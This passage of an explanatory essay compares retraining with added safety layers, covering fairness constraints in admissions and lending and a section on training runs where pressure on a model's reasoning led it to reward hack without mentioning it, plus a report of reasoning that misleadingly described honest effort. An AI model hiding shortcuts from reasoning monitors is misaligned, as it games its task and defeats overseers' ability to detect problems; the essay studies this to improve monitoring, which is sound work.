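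Lipton and colleagues prove a general version for acceptance decisions. If the share accepted from each group is fixed, the most accurate rule accepts the people most likely to succeed in each group, which amounts to a separate threshold for each group. Any other rule with the same shares accepts someone less likely to succeed in place of someone more likely to.

The researchers also tested the idea on about 9,000 applicants to a US master's program. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Without a constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. A constraint raised this to at most 77.6 percent. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and nearly 100 percent with less than a 1 percent loss of accuracy. The constraint also turned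 43 acceptances into rejections, and 5 of those applicants were women whose other data resembled men's.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), the constrained admissions model favored fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This would put women who applied to study machine learning at a disadvantage, so over time the constraint could reinforce the imbalance it was meant to correct.

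Separate thresholds also have a serious drawback, because they openly treat people differently by group. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of this is disputed. They also assume that the decision-maker knows each person's true chance of success, which biased records may not reveal. Where the law forbids using the attribute in a decision, a constraint during training may still be the best option. However, *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) notes that later work proved, for classification, that fair predictors without access to the attribute still implicitly rely on estimates of it.

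A company that never recorded the attribute might try to guess it and then equalize predictions between the guessed groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove that this doesn't guarantee equality between the real ones. In their example, two groups of equal size have scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | Share of first group | Share of second group |
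|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% |

Scores are spread evenly within each range. The best guess is that everyone below 0.5 belongs to the first group and everyone above it to the second, which is right for 90 percent of people. To equalize the guessed groups with as little error as possible, the model adds 0.3 to every score below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. Both guessed groups then have predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8.

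If a lender approves everyone with a prediction above 0.55, it approves half of each guessed group, so an audit based on the guesses finds no gap. But it approves 60 percent of the real first group and only 40 percent of the real second group. The audit misses this gap because everyone the model assigns to the wrong group belongs to the first group and has a score above the cutoff.

Generali Lince and colleagues propose using the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single guess. Their method is a layer because it adjusts a finished model's predictions, so it suits companies that can't retrain a model they bought. Developers still have to train a classifier for the attribute on people whose group they know. Correcting a disparity can therefore require the data that masking withheld, whether developers make the correction during training or afterward, as Meta did for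 its advertising system.

### Training that hid the evidence

Retraining can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended, and Google measured how often the model used one without mentioning it.

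The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

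If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, and those with a mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning to find hacks would have missed four times as many, even though a count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

Penalizing a model for discussing a shortcut in its reasoning can train it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning discusses the shortcut. A discussed shortcut then earns 0.5, less than the honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. Training favors the unmentioned shortcut, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. Removing the incentive means lowering the reward for the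 shortcut itself, which requires a way to recognize it in the solution.

A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning misleadingly described trying to solve the problem.

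In *CBF-RL*, a simulated robot can reduce its penalty only by approaching the obstacle more slowly or steering away, both of which make a collision less likely. A language model, however, can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by writing something else, which may hide the problem. Developers should therefore avoid training against a warning sign they want to use to detect a problem. Goblins are an exception because the word itself was the problem, so training it away hid nothing.

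### Choosing a response

A layer is most attractive when developers can specify everything they want to forbid, as they can for a collision. The goblin problem was harder to specify than it looked, because a list based on the first complaints would have missed pigeons, and a list of every animal would have caught legitimate mentions of frogs. When developers can't clearly define what to forbid, retraining on many examples may generalize better than a list, though they still have to test which rule the model has learned.

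They should also check whether the objective rewards the forbidden result. OpenAI's audit suggests collecting pairs of outputs for the same task, one with the unwanted feature and one without, and checking which the reward scores higher. If the unwanted output usually scores higher, the layer has to work against the policy every time, and it is better to fix the reward. If the two score about the same or the safe output scores higher, as in the robot arena, the layer mostly has to catch mistakes.

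The choice between retraining and adding a layer matters more if the policy will keep learning while the layer is in place. The policy can then learn behavior that the layer misses, as it did in Road Runner. A frozen policy can't, so a test of the layer stays informative for longer, provided the inputs don't change. But learning continues between releases if a company trains each model partly on the outputs of earlier ones. If the developers collect those outputs before the layer acts, a habit that the layer hides from users can get into the next model's training data.

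The choice also depends on whether the layer will always be present. The theorem about perfect filters assumes it will, and the policy in *CBF-RL* that trained with only a filter shows what can happen when it isn't. Anyone who can download a model can run it without the developer's filters, and Codex users can delete the instruction about goblins with one command. If a layer may be absent, the policy has to be acceptable without it, and developers should test it without the layer.

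How much evidence developers need depends on how much harm a single miss could do. An extra goblin does almost no harm, so a weak instruction is good enough while a better model is in training. A robot that fails in 7.3 percent of runs may be fine in a padded laboratory, but it has less than an even chance of getting through ten runs without a collision. With the filter on, that chance is about 90 percent. Where one miss could kill someone, even the lower failure rate is far too high, and developers need to use a layer backed by a proof, permit fewer tasks, or not deploy the system.

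Teams often use the faster fix first. Suppose a fault causes 100 incidents a day. Adding a layer would immediately stop 80 percent of them, while retraining would stop 95 percent but take 60 days.

| Response | Incidents in first 60 days | Incidents per day afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Layer only | 1,200 | 20 |
| Retraining only | 6,000 | 5 |
| Both | 1,200 | 1 |

Retraining alone would take more than a year to catch up with the layer alone, because so many incidents happen during the wait. The figure of 1 incident a day for retraining plus the layer assumes the layer still catches 80 percent of the incidents that remain after retraining. It may catch fewer if those are of a kind it doesn't recognize.

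### Using both

The *CBF-RL* results support keeping the layer where possible, even once a retrained model is ready. With the filter on, the policy trained with both parts succeeded in 99.0 percent of runs, and the one trained with the filter alone succeeded in 98.8 percent. Retraining helps more when the filter fails. If the filter were off in 5 percent of runs, the first policy would fail in about 1.3 percent of all runs and the second in about 4.2 percent.

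AI companies already combine training with added safety layers. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists training, safeguards that act while the model is in use, and monitoring after launch as separate protections. Each can cover some failures of the others, but not if they all fail on the same cases. This may happen if developers use one classifier both to train the policy and to screen its outputs. They can reduce this risk by keeping a separate classifier or a sample of human reviews out of training and using it only to check the results.
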